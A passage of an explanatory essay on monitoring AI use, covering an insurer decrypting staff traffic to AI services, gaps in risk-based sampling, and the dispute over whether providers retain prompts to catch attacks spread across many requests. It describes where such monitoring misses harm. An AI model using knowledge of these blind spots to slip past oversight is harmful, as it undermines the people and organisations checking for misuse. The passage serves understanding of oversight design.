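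These results are old, and vendors have fixed some of the faults, so they don't give the failure rate of a proxy the insurer would buy today. They do show that the insurer should test its proxy with invalid certificates before trusting it. The insurer could also decrypt only traffic to AI services, and not staff's traffic to banking and medical websites, which would help with privacy as well. But an attacker who steals the proxy's signing key may be able to impersonate any website to the insurer's laptops, including those whose traffic the proxy never decrypts.

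### Facts and values

Better data would narrow some of these disagreements. Companies could publish what share of the harm they discover came through lightly monitored routes, which would help show whether sampling by risk works. They could also repeat the approval experiment on developers' own projects. In the retention dispute, Anthropic and OpenAI agree that some attacks appear only across many requests, and both now plan to look for those attacks with automated systems while the customer stores the text. Shared tests with simulated attacks could compare how many this approach misses with how many are missed when the provider stores the text. Both companies also have commercial reasons for their positions, since zero retention attracts customers and a safety requirement is easier to keep if rivals adopt it.

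Even if the insurer knew that reading every prompt would prevent two leaks of medical details a year, people would still disagree about how much privacy employees should give up to protect other people's. A claimant might think preventing those leaks is well worth the intrusion on four hundred handlers, while a handler might not.

The dispute over retention is also about who should bear a risk. If an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital, the harm falls on people who never agreed to that risk, while retention puts the confidential records of law firms' and banks' clients at some risk. Better detection rates would clarify this trade-off, but people could still reasonably disagree about which group deserves more protection.
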